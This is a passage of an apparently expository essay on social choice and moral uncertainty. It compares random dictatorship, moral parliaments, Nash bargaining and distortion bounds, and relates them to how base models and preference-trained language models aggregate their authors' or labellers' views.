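A person who accepts Diamond's argument also gives a different answer from a base model, because that person always recommends tossing a coin. A base model that learned from equal numbers of authors favouring each patient would name the first patient in half its runs and the second in the other half, each time with reasons for preferring that patient. The sampling would choose between the patients as a coin toss does, but the model would never recommend tossing a coin.

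### Random dictatorship as a kind of utilitarianism

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey accept Diamond's conclusion and define a form of utilitarianism that fits it. People do not always choose in the same way, so they describe each person by a probability distribution over utility functions, πᵢ. The planner's distribution is a weighted average of these:

π = Σ αᵢ · πᵢ

where αᵢ is the weight of person i. This has the same form as the mixture formula for a base model. They call such a planner a weighted utilitarian, and say that the idea is equivalent to random dictatorship. In Diamond's example, their planner gives each policy an even chance.

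They prove that a planner is a weighted utilitarian exactly when the planner's choice probabilities preserve whatever the people's choice probabilities have in common. For example, if everyone picks x at least twice as often as y from some list of options, the planner must too.

The main attraction is that nobody has to compare how strongly different people feel. In one example, 90% of one group prefers option a to option b, 70% of a second group prefers b, and the planner gives the groups equal weight. If everyone feels equally strongly, adding up utilities always selects a. If the second group feels three times as strongly, it always selects b. Data on people's choices cannot show which case is true. The weighted utilitarian chooses a 60% of the time in both cases, but it ignores how much each group has at stake.

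This gives random dictatorship a principled defence when nobody knows how strong people's preferences are. It does not give the planner a single ranking, and it rules out the compromise, k. No author ever chooses k from the four policies, and the planner has to respect what their choices have in common, so the planner never chooses k either.

With the utilities above, Harsanyi's third premise requires the opposite, that k be better than the draw. Both conditions require the planner to respect unanimity, but Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's concerns what each author would choose if deciding alone, while Harsanyi's concerns which of two results each author would prefer. Harsanyi's condition is more useful for a combined ethic, because people who look for a compromise already know that they won't all get their first choice.

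### Reasons and answerability

List and Pettit point out that committees, parties and churches have to justify their decisions to members and outsiders, so they want judgements that follow from general principles. Pettit builds a theory of group agency on this need. In his view, a group is an agent if its judgements and intentions fit together over time. For example, it gives up beliefs when it finds evidence against them and acts on the beliefs it keeps. A group is also a person, in a limited institutional sense, if it can acknowledge its judgements as its own and accept criticism when it fails to live up to them.

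A political party can meet this standard, but the general public cannot. A poll may find majorities for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. It would be unfair to accuse the public of inconsistency, because each person's views may be consistent and no one has committed to making the combined views consistent.

Across separate conversations, a base model resembles the public more than the party. Suppose the hospital gets the answer x on Monday and y on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it shows the model both answers and asks for an explanation. The explanation may be good, since some authors are skilled at resolving apparent conflicts. But it will come from whichever author fits the new prompt, and it will be unconnected to the draws that produced the first two answers. Nor will it carry over to a new conversation on Thursday, which will start from the same weights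 as Monday's.

People are also inconsistent, and Pettit expects rational unity only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions. But a person who sees the contradiction can give up one of the two views, or explain the difference and stand by the explanation. Nothing comparable happens to the mixture unless someone trains the model again.

The mixture does better within a single answer. If the model draws an author with outlook A, the text gives that author's reasons for x, and they do support x. But they don't explain why the hospital got an answer based on outlook A rather than B. A random draw determined that, and its result is no reason for x.

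Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's beliefs is only an indirect way of talking about the beliefs of all or most of its members. On this account, a base model's "view" could be just the summary that 45% of its authors favour x, 35% favour y and 20% favour z. That summary is useful, but the hospital cannot use it alone to decide what to do.

The people who lose also have an interest in how the decision was made. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask why someone on the losing side should accept a consensus statement that a language model writes from many people's opinions. A losing voter can see how a majority vote works, but nobody can inspect the model's calculation, someone may have tampered with it, and another run might come out differently. They conclude that a procedure for reconciling competing interests and values has to be fair, simple, secure,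 transparent and contestable.

A ballot drawn from a hat in public meets most of these standards, because the voters can count the ballots and watch the draw. With a base model, nobody can list the authors or check their weights, and the user can't see whose ballot produced the answer, or even that there was a draw. Lazar and Manuali add that democratic values matter much more for decisions backed by state power than for a chatbot's conversational norms. The complaint is therefore serious if the hospital intends to adopt the answer as policy, but minor if someone is only curious.

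They also value how people change their preferences by engaging with opponents. A mixture only averages what authors would write, so authors with outlook A never persuade those with outlook B.

It is also unclear why anyone should defer to a single author the model has drawn. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, considers whether the judgements of people who rate a model's answers during post-training extend the developer's own views to new cases, serve as evidence about some fact, or carry authority of their own. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has such authority, but thinks a randomly chosen, representative group could have some, provided the developer consents.

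An author in the training text was not trying to extend the developer's views. If the author's opinion is evidence about what is right, so are the other 99 opinions, which the draw discards. The author also doesn't meet Coyne's standard for authority, because they are one person whose chance of selection depends on how much they wrote.

### Authors who already combine outlooks

Many people write to reconcile moral outlooks, whereas the argument so far treats every author as a partisan of A, B or C. Hospital ethics committees publish compromises, and philosophers propose theories of how to weigh rival moral views. A base model that learns from such texts has combined ethics among its components. One might therefore say that it already has the combined ethic this section describes.

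Suppose 25 more authors write about the scarce medicine, each as much as one of the original 100, and all put k first. The base model then gives x 36%, y 28%, z 16% and k 20%, so the compromise now has a real chance. Some of the 25 may be committees that count as agents in Pettit's sense, because they settled on principles together and can defend the results.

But adding a combined ethic to a mixture doesn't make the whole mixture a combined ethic. The compromise governs 20% of the answers, and in the other 80% a single partisan outlook determines each answer. Adding the new authors also makes the model less consistent across conversations, because the chance that two separate answers come from the same outlook falls from about 37% to about 27%.

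People also disagree about how to combine outlooks. One committee might choose k because it wins the pairwise votes, another might add up utilities using its own weights, and a third might recommend a lottery. The base model samples among these methods just as it samples among A, B and C, so its choice of method is also a random dictatorship.

The share of such authors could be much larger. If authors with the same combined ethic had 90% of the weight, they would govern five separate answers in a row about 59% of the time. For a 95% chance, they would need about 99% of the weight. If all the authors held the same combined ethic, the mixture would express that ethic whichever author was drawn, but the authors would have done the combining before the model learned from them.

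The objection is more persuasive if the operator prompts the model for the decisions of a committee that has to reconcile outlooks A, B and C. This could shift most of the weight to authors who write such decisions. Many different committees fit that description, so the operator would also have to state the committee's principles and add its earlier decisions to each new prompt. The answers might then stay consistent from year to year, rank k first for the same reasons each time, and change when someone points out a mistake. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real models keep to such a role.

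If it worked, the hospital would have a combined ethic. The model would supply the committee's way of reasoning, but the operator would have chosen the committee and kept its records. Another operator could use the same base model to simulate a committed supporter of outlook B.

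## Drawing a moral theory by lot in moral philosophy

A doctor deciding alone can face the same problem as the hospital. She may think outlook A is the most likely to be right, give some weight to B and C, and still have to choose a policy today. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about right and wrong that would remain even if she knew all the other relevant facts. They describe it with credences, or degrees of confidence in different moral theories. If her credences in A, B and C are 45%, 35% and 20%, they match the weights of the 100 authors, and she could choose by drawing one outlook at random with those probabilities.

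The doctor's weights mean something different, though. Her 20% is her estimate of how likely outlook C is to be right, whereas among the authors 20% is the share of people who hold C. Those people could complain if their view never counted, but ignoring a theory doesn't wrong it, so she needs a reason for the draw other than fairness to voters.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare the main proposals with a simple example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, and she has some credence in each of four moral views.

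| View | Credence | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare matters | 40% | pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs matter too, but clams hardly do | 30% | linguine |
| Animal Welfare: all animals matter | 10% | lentil curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20% | linguine, lentil curry |

Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the view she finds most likely, Human Welfare, and orders the pie, although she is 60% confident that ordering it is wrong. The rule's result also depends on how she divides up her views. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, with the 90% spread equally over ten versions of utilitarianism. Each version has only 9%, so under the rule this person follows egoism.

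My Favourite Option avoids that problem by choosing the option most likely to be permissible. That is the linguine, at 50%, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. But this rule ignores how wrong it would be to choose each dish if doing so were impermissible.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a rule called maximising expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it, and the rule averages this over the theories, weighting each by one's credence in it. Newberry and Ord think the rule would plausibly select the curry, though their example doesn't give the strengths needed to calculate this. Suppose that under the three welfare views each step down in enjoyment costs 1 point, that harm to pigs or clams costs 50 under any view that counts it, and that breaking No Pork's rule costs 100. The pie then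 averages −40, the linguine −5.8 and the curry −1.6.

These sums assume that all four views measure wrongness on one scale, and many philosophers doubt that such different theories can share one. A random draw doesn't need a common scale. If No Pork's 20% is split evenly between the two dishes it permits, a draw gives Kira a 40% chance of the pie, a 40% chance of the linguine and a 20% chance of the curry. It also doesn't matter how finely she divides up her views, since ten versions of utilitarianism get 90% between them, the same as if she counted them as one view.

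### Delegates who expect a lottery

Newberry and Ord instead favour the moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Ord. Kira imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, here 40, 30, 10 and 20, and she does what the parliament decides. The parliament could use many voting rules. Newberry and Ord tentatively choose proportional chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

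Newberry and Ord add a period of negotiation to this random dictatorship. Before the vote, delegates can trade votes on one question for votes on another, put new options on the list, or agree to back a compromise. They think the name "Random Dictator" doesn't suit their method because the winning ballot may already be a compromise.

The prospect of a lottery gives every delegate a reason to negotiate. In a parliament of 100, a bloc of 51 delegates can ignore the other 49 under plurality voting, whereas under proportional chances an option with only five votes has a 5% chance of being chosen. Even a large majority therefore gains by offering a small minority an option it prefers to the majority's favourite.

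In the doctor's parliament, with the utilities used earlier, all 100 delegates prefer the compromise k to the draw. If they can make a binding agreement, they all vote for k, and the lottery is certain to select it. A base model trained on text by the 100 authors starts with the same ballots but never answers k, because the authors wrote separately and sampling gives the holders of one outlook no chance to offer anything to the holders of another.

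Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to settle on the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, but that agreement is harder to reach than they suggest. The Human Welfare delegates rank the curry last of the three dishes, so they prefer any lottery that includes the other dishes to being sure of the curry. They would give up the pie only in return for something outside this dinner, such as votes on a question that matters more to them. Newberry and Ord allow such trades if the parliament considers several decisions together.

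A lottery could also pick an option that almost every delegate rejects. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but that Kira then take the option with the most votes. Real members of parliament would see through the trick, but because Kira's delegates are imaginary, she can stipulate that they don't.

The twist can fail when the bargaining is incomplete. Suppose the Animal Welfare delegates persuade all 20 No Pork delegates, who lose nothing by doing so, to vote for the curry. The votes are now 40 for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, so Kira orders the pie, which 60 of the 100 delegates consider wrong. Those 60 would unite behind one dish if they knew that the most votes would win, but they expect a lottery, in which uniting would leave the pie's chance at 40%.

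### Objections to drawing a theory

Without negotiation, how much is at stake doesn't affect the draw. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who must choose between three options in a case about a medicine and is evenly divided over whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of the options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both, and MacAskill and colleagues think she should choose it. A draw never selects it, because it is not the best option on either view. Whichever option the draw selects, Susan is 50% confident that it is extremely wrong.

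A draw can also seem arbitrary, a complaint MacAskill and colleagues make in passing about ties between a person's most likely theories. They also describe John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If either view may guide him on any given day, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. If he drew a new view each day, the chance of drawing those two views in that order would be one in four.

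Some people have nevertheless proposed a sortition model, which picks a theory by lot without any parliament. Someone with 20% credence in Kantianism, 30% in virtue ethics and 50% in utilitarianism would follow each theory in that share of their decisions, chosen at random. Supporters point out that this is quick, and that a theory with slightly more credence than its rivals doesn't determine every decision.

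Critics compare this to a choice between two envelopes, one of which contains $10. You are 55% confident that it is the first. You pay $1 for an envelope and then get 100 chances to switch, at $1 each. If you followed a new draw every time, you would switch in about half the rounds and pay about $50 for a prize of $10. Keeping even the less likely envelope would be better. Similarly, someone who keeps changing theories may abandon one project after another and do worse, by every theory's standards, than if they had stuck to any one of them. In one version of the model, people draw again only when their credences change. This reduces the switching, but one unlucky draw could then leave someone following a theory with 5% credence for years.

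Supporters have conceded another fault. Suppose one theory permits punching someone and all the others forbid it, while every theory permits not punching them. If the draw picks the permissive theory, punching is as acceptable as refraining. One repair is to draw another theory to choose among the options the first leaves open, and to continue until one option remains. Voting theorists use this procedure, called random serial dictatorship, for ballots with ties. It works if the first theory drawn is indifferent, but if that theory favours the punch even slightly, later draws cannot prevent it.

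People object most strongly to the small chance that a draw will lead you to do something terrible. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George into its path, killing him. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it, so a draw gives a 10% chance that you kill George. Negotiation between the theories doesn't help, because any change in that probability is better according to one theory and worse according to the other.

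The three philosophers disagree about this verdict. One finds randomising plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes the option most likely to win after the negotiation, so George is safe. This resembles greedy decoding of a one-token verdict, except that the probabilities are those left after the theories' representatives have bargained. For the 100 authors, greedy decoding gives x, while this rule gives the doctor k.

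The drawback is that a minority theory may lose all influence. In a long series of cases like George's, with nothing to trade, the theory with 10% credence would never decide the outcome. Newberry and Ord count the protection of minorities as an advantage of proportional chances, but their own modification gives up that protection whenever the delegates fail to agree.

### Bargaining with the draw as a fallback

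Newberry and Ord describe the negotiation informally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace it with an exact model, the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash. It selects the agreement a that maximises

Π (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(d))^pᵢ

where uᵢ is theory i's utility scale, pᵢ is the person's credence in the theory, and d is the disagreement point, meaning what happens if the talks fail. Each bracket is a theory's gain from the agreement, and an agreement may itself be a lottery. Multiplying one theory's scale by ten multiplies every candidate's score by the same factor, so the choice stays the same and the theories need no common scale.

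When people negotiate a contract, the disagreement point is usually a matter of fact. Theories inside one person's head don't really negotiate, so someone has to stipulate the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and the "random dictator point", at which the person draws a theory at random, using their credences as the probabilities, and does what it ranks first. Greaves uses the random dictator point in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*.

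For the doctor, Nash's solution with the draw as the fallback gives k a probability of 100%. But the solution can also be the draw itself. Greaves considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. With only two options, no agreement is better than the draw for both theories, so under Nash's solution the person should eat meat with a probability of 90%.

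Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that bargaining over two options also leads to the draw if the fallback is the worst result for each theory. Let each theory's utility run from 0 for its worse option to 1 for its better one. If the first theory's favourite has probability q, that theory gains q and the other gains 1 − q. With credences p and 1 − p, the bargainers maximise the product q^p · (1 − q)^(1−p), which is largest when q equals p. They would therefore choose a lottery in proportion to credence even when that lottery is not the fallback.

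The result changes when a good compromise is available. In another of their examples, one option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a third is worth 0.7 to both. With the same fallback, Nash's solution selects the third option when the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%, which is also the range in which both theories rank it above the draw.

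Newberry and Ord argue that maximizing expected choice-worthiness tends to select extreme options, and that an option that is decent on both theories can be more appropriate even if its average is lower. They hope the parliament will choose such compromises. Suppose two theories are equally likely. The first values option A at 10 and option B at 1, the second values A at 1 and B at 10, and both value a middle option at 5. Drawing a theory at random and following it has an expected value of 5.5 on each theory. Delegates who care about expected value and expect a lottery would turn down the middle option, so proportional chances voting doesn't produce it either.

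Results also depend on how many questions the parliament considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to work against human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell in this table shows choice-worthiness, with the utilitarian value first.

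| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work against extinction | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Fund homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny treats the two questions separately, the bargaining solution is a fair coin toss for each. The average value is 0 on both theories, and there is a 25% chance of killing one person and funding the homeless, which is bad on both. If she treats them together, the solution follows each theory on the question where its stakes are higher, and the result is worth 9 on both theories.

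Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious defect, because any decision about how much to bundle seems arbitrary, and nobody can bundle a lifetime of choices. Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament has the same difficulty. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can decide both questions at once, so on this view she should. This answer is sensible for Jenny but helps less with questions nobody can foresee. A base model that answers her two questions in separate conversations treats them separately, whatever she prefers.

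In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choice-worthiness. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), finds bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior, according to the passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote.

### Theories with enormous stakes

Under a rule that responds to stakes, a tiny credence can determine how someone spends their whole life, which philosophers call fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. If Heiyau maximises expected choice-worthiness, even a minute credence in insect suffering can lead her to spend nearly all her time and money on a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless.

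A random draw limits fanaticism because a theory with one-in-a-million credence governs only about one decision in a million, however high the stakes would be if it were true. The draw ignores stakes, which is also why it fails in Susan's case. Negotiation takes some account of stakes. Delegates can concede questions that matter little to them in order to win the ones that matter most, but they have a limited number of votes to trade.

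Nash's solution is less secure, because the fallback affects each side's bargaining strength. Suppose a common-sense theory has 99% credence and an extreme theory 1%, and each prefers a different option. If the fallback is 100 times as bad as conceding for the common-sense theory, but no worse than conceding for the extreme theory, the formula selects the extreme theory's option outright. If the fallback is the draw, that option gets only a 1% chance.

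Fanaticism isn't clearly a mistake. Many people would accept that a small chance of doing something gravely wrong is a reason for caution, even though Heiyau's conclusion seems absurd. Newberry and Ord also cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless, overly timid or intransitive. The parliament is intransitive, because majorities of its delegates can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as majorities of voters can.

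### Dividing money instead of drawing lots

Some decisions can be divided between moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Suppose her credences are 60% and 40%, and that under each theory a dollar spent on the favoured cause is worth five times a dollar spent on the other. If the two theories' scales are comparable, maximising expected choice-worthiness sends everything to deworming. A draw weighted by her credences sends everything to deworming with a probability of 60%, and otherwise everything to soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should give 60% of the money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, and they note that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, divides its funds among different worldviews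 in a similar spirit.

If every dollar does the same amount of good, splitting the money and drawing lots have the same expected value on each theory, 3.4 per dollar on the first and 2.6 on the second, so Nash's formula ranks them equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum, and they count this against the bargaining approach. They also mention a possible defence, that if many donors each tossed such a coin, the total would come out close to a split. The same applies to a base model that advises thousands of donors, but not to one that advises a hospital once.

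Kaczmarek and colleagues start with the resources already split. They imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and who trades with the others only if both sides gain. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had already proposed dividing resources this way.

Trade matters because separate spending can cancel out. In one of their cases, Jane is evenly torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one on which creating people is wrong. She spends half her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, leaving the population unchanged. Suppose each theory values spending the whole sum on its own project at +10, on the opposite project at −10 and on malaria nets at +3. Then the split is worth 0 on both theories, and a coin toss for the whole sum has an expected value of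 0 on both. Giving everything to malaria nets is worth 3 on both, so the two representatives agree to do that.

Some resources lose their value when divided. In one case, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and there is only time to block one shaft fully against a flood. Splitting the bricks between the shafts drowns every animal. Jane, who must decide, is evenly torn between a view that counts a canary's life as equal to a giraffe's and one that counts it as a quarter as much. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues return to the lottery and give each view's representative a ticket with a chance of winning equal to Jane's credence in that view.

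Without an agreement, the representatives would protect different shafts, and the draw would be worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. If Jane protects neither shaft, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive, which is worth 18 on the first view and 9 on the second. (Kaczmarek and colleagues put these values at 16 and 8, which doesn't match their count of survivors but leads to the same conclusion.) Both representatives therefore agree before the draw that Jane should leave the bricks alone, whoever wins.

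## How much welfare the lottery loses

With the utilities from the earlier examples, the ballot draw gives the 100 hospital authors a total expected utility of 40.35, whereas the compromise k would give them 80. Those utilities are invented, though, and a voting rule receives only the rankings. Theorists therefore work out the most welfare a rule could lose under any utilities that fit the rankings.

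### Distortion

The usual measure of this loss is distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to a rule's expected total welfare. A rule with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best total in expectation.

The worst case depends on which utilities count as possible. Rankings alone can't put different voters on a common scale, as Shah notes in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026). *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) follows the common practice of making each voter's utilities add up to one, which gives all voters the same scale and keeps the relative strength of each person's preferences.

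If every hospital author splits their utility evenly between their first and second choices, k is worth 50 in total and the draw is worth 18.25, a ratio of about 2.7. No other utilities that add up to one and fit these rankings give a higher ratio.

Now suppose every author cares only about their first choice. The best policy is x, which is worth 45, and the draw is worth 36.5 on average, so it loses little. But the ballots haven't changed, so the Borda count and pairwise majority voting still choose k, which is now worth nothing to anyone. Their distortion therefore has no upper limit. The draw avoids this problem because it always selects somebody's favourite.

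### Growth with the number of options

Gkatzelis and colleagues report that the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to m^1.5, where m is the number of options. Distortion grows with the square root of m for the best rules that use chance, and with m² for the best rules that don't, which include plurality. At 100 options, ignoring constant factors, the distortions are 1,000, 10 and 10,000 respectively.

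An example with 10,000 voters and 100 options shows where the large loss comes from. Only 1,000 of the voters care much about the outcome. Each of them splits their utility evenly between a favourite and a compromise that all 1,000 share. Their favourites are spread over 25 options, with 40 voters for each. The other 9,000 voters are nearly indifferent. Their favourites are among 24 other options, and each voter spreads their utility evenly over their favourite and 50 options that nobody ranks first.

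The compromise has a welfare of 500. The lottery picks an indifferent voter 90% of the time, and that voter's favourite is worth about 7. The other 10% of the time, it picks a voter whose favourite is worth 20. The lottery's average is about 8.6, so the compromise is worth about 58 times as much. A similar example with 400 options gives a ratio of about 430.

Four policies leave little room for such losses, but free-text answers leave more.

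### Distances between outlooks

In a second model, every voter and option has a position, and the distance from a voter to an option measures how bad the option is for that voter. The hospital's policies could be positioned by how much weight they give each concern. Suppose that x, y and z are 2 units from each other, that k is 1 unit from each of them, and that each author has the same position as their favourite policy. The authors' total distance to k is 100, and their expected total distance to the policy drawn is 127.

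In this model, Anshelevich and Postl prove that random dictatorship gives an average total distance of at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum, where n is the number of voters. For 100 authors the limit is 2.98, however many options there are. No rule without chance can guarantee less than 3 times the minimum. If one voter prefers a and another prefers b, one of them may stand at their favourite while the other stands halfway between the two. Choosing the halfway voter's favourite gives three times the minimum total distance, whereas a coin toss gives twice the minimum on average.

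Shah has the best guarantee so far, 2.1441, and no rule can do better than about 2.1126. His rule extends the maximal lottery by letting each voter choose the best of a random number of draws from it. He obtained the proofs with a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and checked them himself. Random dictatorship's worst case is at most 40% worse than the best known guarantee.

That comparison is reassuring only if distances describe moral disagreement well. Under this model, if two people are both close to x and one of them is also close to k, the other can't be far from k. Moral outlooks with strict prohibitions can break this condition. Two doctors may both favour x, while one finds k nearly as good and the other thinks any scoring of patients is forbidden.

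### Ballots that are partly random

Voters in both models rank options exactly by utility or distance. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that rankings are noisy. Each voter has utilities between 0 and 1 and names option j first with probability

e^(β·uⱼ) / Σ e^(β·uᵢ)

where the sum runs over all m options and β measures how closely ballots follow utilities. The same formula then picks the second choice from the options that remain, and so on.

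They prove that the distortion of random dictatorship is at most m · e^β. The best option's numerator is at least 1 and the denominator is at most m · e^β, so the draw selects the best option with probability at least 1 / (m · e^β). For precise ballots, they construct cases where the distortion is nearly m.

With 101 options, their construction has 100 equally common kinds of voter. Each kind values its own favourite at 1, a shared compromise at, say, 0.95 and everything else at 0. The average value is 0.95 for the compromise and 0.01 for any other option. When β is 10, voters name the compromise first 38% of the time, and the best total is 2.6 times the draw's expected total. When β is 100, they name it less than 1% of the time and the ratio is 58. As β keeps growing, voters almost always name their favourite, however narrow its lead, and the ratio approaches its upper limit of 95.

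Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most pairwise votes. Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion of both this rule and Borda's is at most β(1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), or about 10 when β is 10, whatever the number of options. Noise helps these rules because it makes lower rankings informative. If the hospital authors cared only about their first choices, they would rank the other three policies in random order, and k would not come second on every ballot.

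| Rule | Utilities add up to one | Distances | Noisy ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | grows with m^1.5 | less than 3 | grows with m |
| Plurality | grows with m² | grows with m | grows with m when β is large |
| Copeland | no limit | 5 at most | about β, for any m |

The last column probably fits moral writing best, because authors do not always give the same answer. But these limits are for the worst possible voters, and they don't show how much welfare the lottery loses in real disagreements.

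### Measuring what a system's choices deliver

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to use people's actual choices to calculate the loss. They study systems that choose between two options at a time, such as two patients who need the same kidney. They describe each option with numbers called features, for example the years of life a patient would gain and the years they have waited. Their central assumption, linearity, is that a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ between people. The system scores options with its own weights, and the larger the difference between the two scores, the more likely it is to choose the higher-scoring option.

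The impact vector has one number for each feature, which shows how much more of that feature people get per question, on average, than they would if the system tossed a coin every time. Each question contributes the difference between its first and second options on that feature, multiplied by the result of subtracting one half from the probability that the system chooses the first option. The number is the average of these contributions over all questions.

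Suppose the first patient would gain four more years of life than the second but has waited two years less. If the system chooses the first patient 70% of the time, its impact compared with a coin toss is +0.8 years of life and −0.4 years of waiting. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. Someone who gives a weight of 1 to life and 0 to waiting has a welfare of 0.8. Someone who gives 1 to life and 3 to waiting has a welfare of −0.4, and would be better off with coin tosses.

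Each person has an ideal system, which always chooses the option that person prefers. The expected impact of a random dictatorship is the weighted average of these systems' impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any average of achievable impacts is also achievable, and that exactly one setting of a system's weights produces each impact strictly inside the achievable range (ignoring changes that never affect a choice). One fixed system can therefore give every person the same expected welfare as the random dictatorship. If 70 of 100 people prefer the first patient, that system chooses the first patient 70% of the time. If everyone agrees on every question, a fixed system can only come close to the random dictatorship, because certainty would require infinite scores.

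A base model is also one fixed system whose random output stands in for drawing a person at random. But the theorem matches only expected welfare, and it adds up welfare one question at a time, so the expected total is the same whether one person decides every question or a new person decides each one. In the case of the two-year treatment, the difference was large because starting and then stopping was the worst result for everyone, and a utility that scores each question separately cannot represent that loss.

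This setting also allows a wider choice of strategy-proof rules than Gibbard's. A majority vote on each question is strategy-proof here, as random dictatorship is, because every question has only two options and voters can't gain by exaggerating.

### Why the loss can be unlimited

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. Their proof uses people who disagree strongly about one feature and agree weakly about another.

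Suppose two people count equally. One gives a patient's age a weight of 1 and the other gives it −1, and both give waiting time a weight of 0.01. The questions combine differences in age and waiting time in every proportion. The two weights on age cancel, so the best system decides by waiting time alone. But each person's ideal system decides almost entirely by age. When the lottery picks between these two systems, the effects of age cancel on average, and waiting time has only about 1% of the effect it has in the best system. The lottery therefore delivers about 1% of the welfare that the best system does. With a shared weight of 0.001, it would deliver about 0.1%.

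The same thing can happen when a small group feels strongly and a large majority feels weakly the other way. The draw then usually favors the majority, which greatly harms the minority.

This loss would be limited if each person's utilities added up to one, but here some people can care far more than others. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's weights from their choices, using a formula in which people with larger weights choose more consistently. A person who answers erratically therefore counts as caring less, although they may only be tired or confused. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss, which gets smaller as people's weights get closer to the group's average, so like-minded groups lose little.

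### Pooled ratings and the randomly drawn labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study the usual form of post-training, which fits one set of scores to everyone's pooled ratings. They prove that if the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, it has the same expected impact as picking one of each question's labellers at random and giving that labeller's answer.

This is because, at the best fit, the fitted system's choices must deliver the same amount of every feature as the labellers' choices did. Otherwise, a small change in that feature's weight would improve the fit. If labellers always choose the option they prefer, and each has the same chance of labelling every question, the procedure is a random dictatorship. If they sometimes choose the other option, they can gain by exaggerating. For example, a labeller who would honestly pick an option 73% of the time does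 better by picking it every time.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result that pooled ratings rank answers by their Borda counts. In fact both results follow from the same condition. Giving each answer its own score, as the Borda result does, amounts to one feature per answer, so matching every feature means matching every answer's Borda count. For the hospital, the best fit works out as follows:

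| Comparison | Authors who prefer k | Fitted probability of choosing k |
|---|---|---|
| k against x | 55% | 58.3% |
| k against y | 65% | 58.3% |
| k against z | 80% | 83.4% |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The fitted probabilities are slightly off for each comparison, but their total is exactly right. A system that chooses with these probabilities picks k over x 58% of the time, and its average impact is the same as a random labeller's. A system that always takes the highest score picks k every time, as the Borda count does. Post-training pushes a model towards high-scoring answers, so harder training brings the assistant closer to the Borda result.

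Even with the random labeller, k does better than under the ballot draw. An author with outlook C picks k when comparing only k and x, but would pick z from the full list. This is also why the result doesn't contradict the proof by Kim and colleagues that nobody can learn a random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons, since that proof is about first choices in a longer list.

### Four sets of human choices

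Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their method to four data sets of choices between two options:

- In the kidney data, people chose between two patients who differed in five features, including years of life gained, years on the waiting list and weekly working hours. Each person answered about 400 questions.
- In the food donation data, 19 people connected with 412 Food Rescue, a programme that passes on surplus food, each made 45 choices between possible recipients.
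- In Moral Machine, an online experiment with trolley problems, participants chose which of two groups of characters to save. The analysis covers those who gave between 100 and 500 answers.
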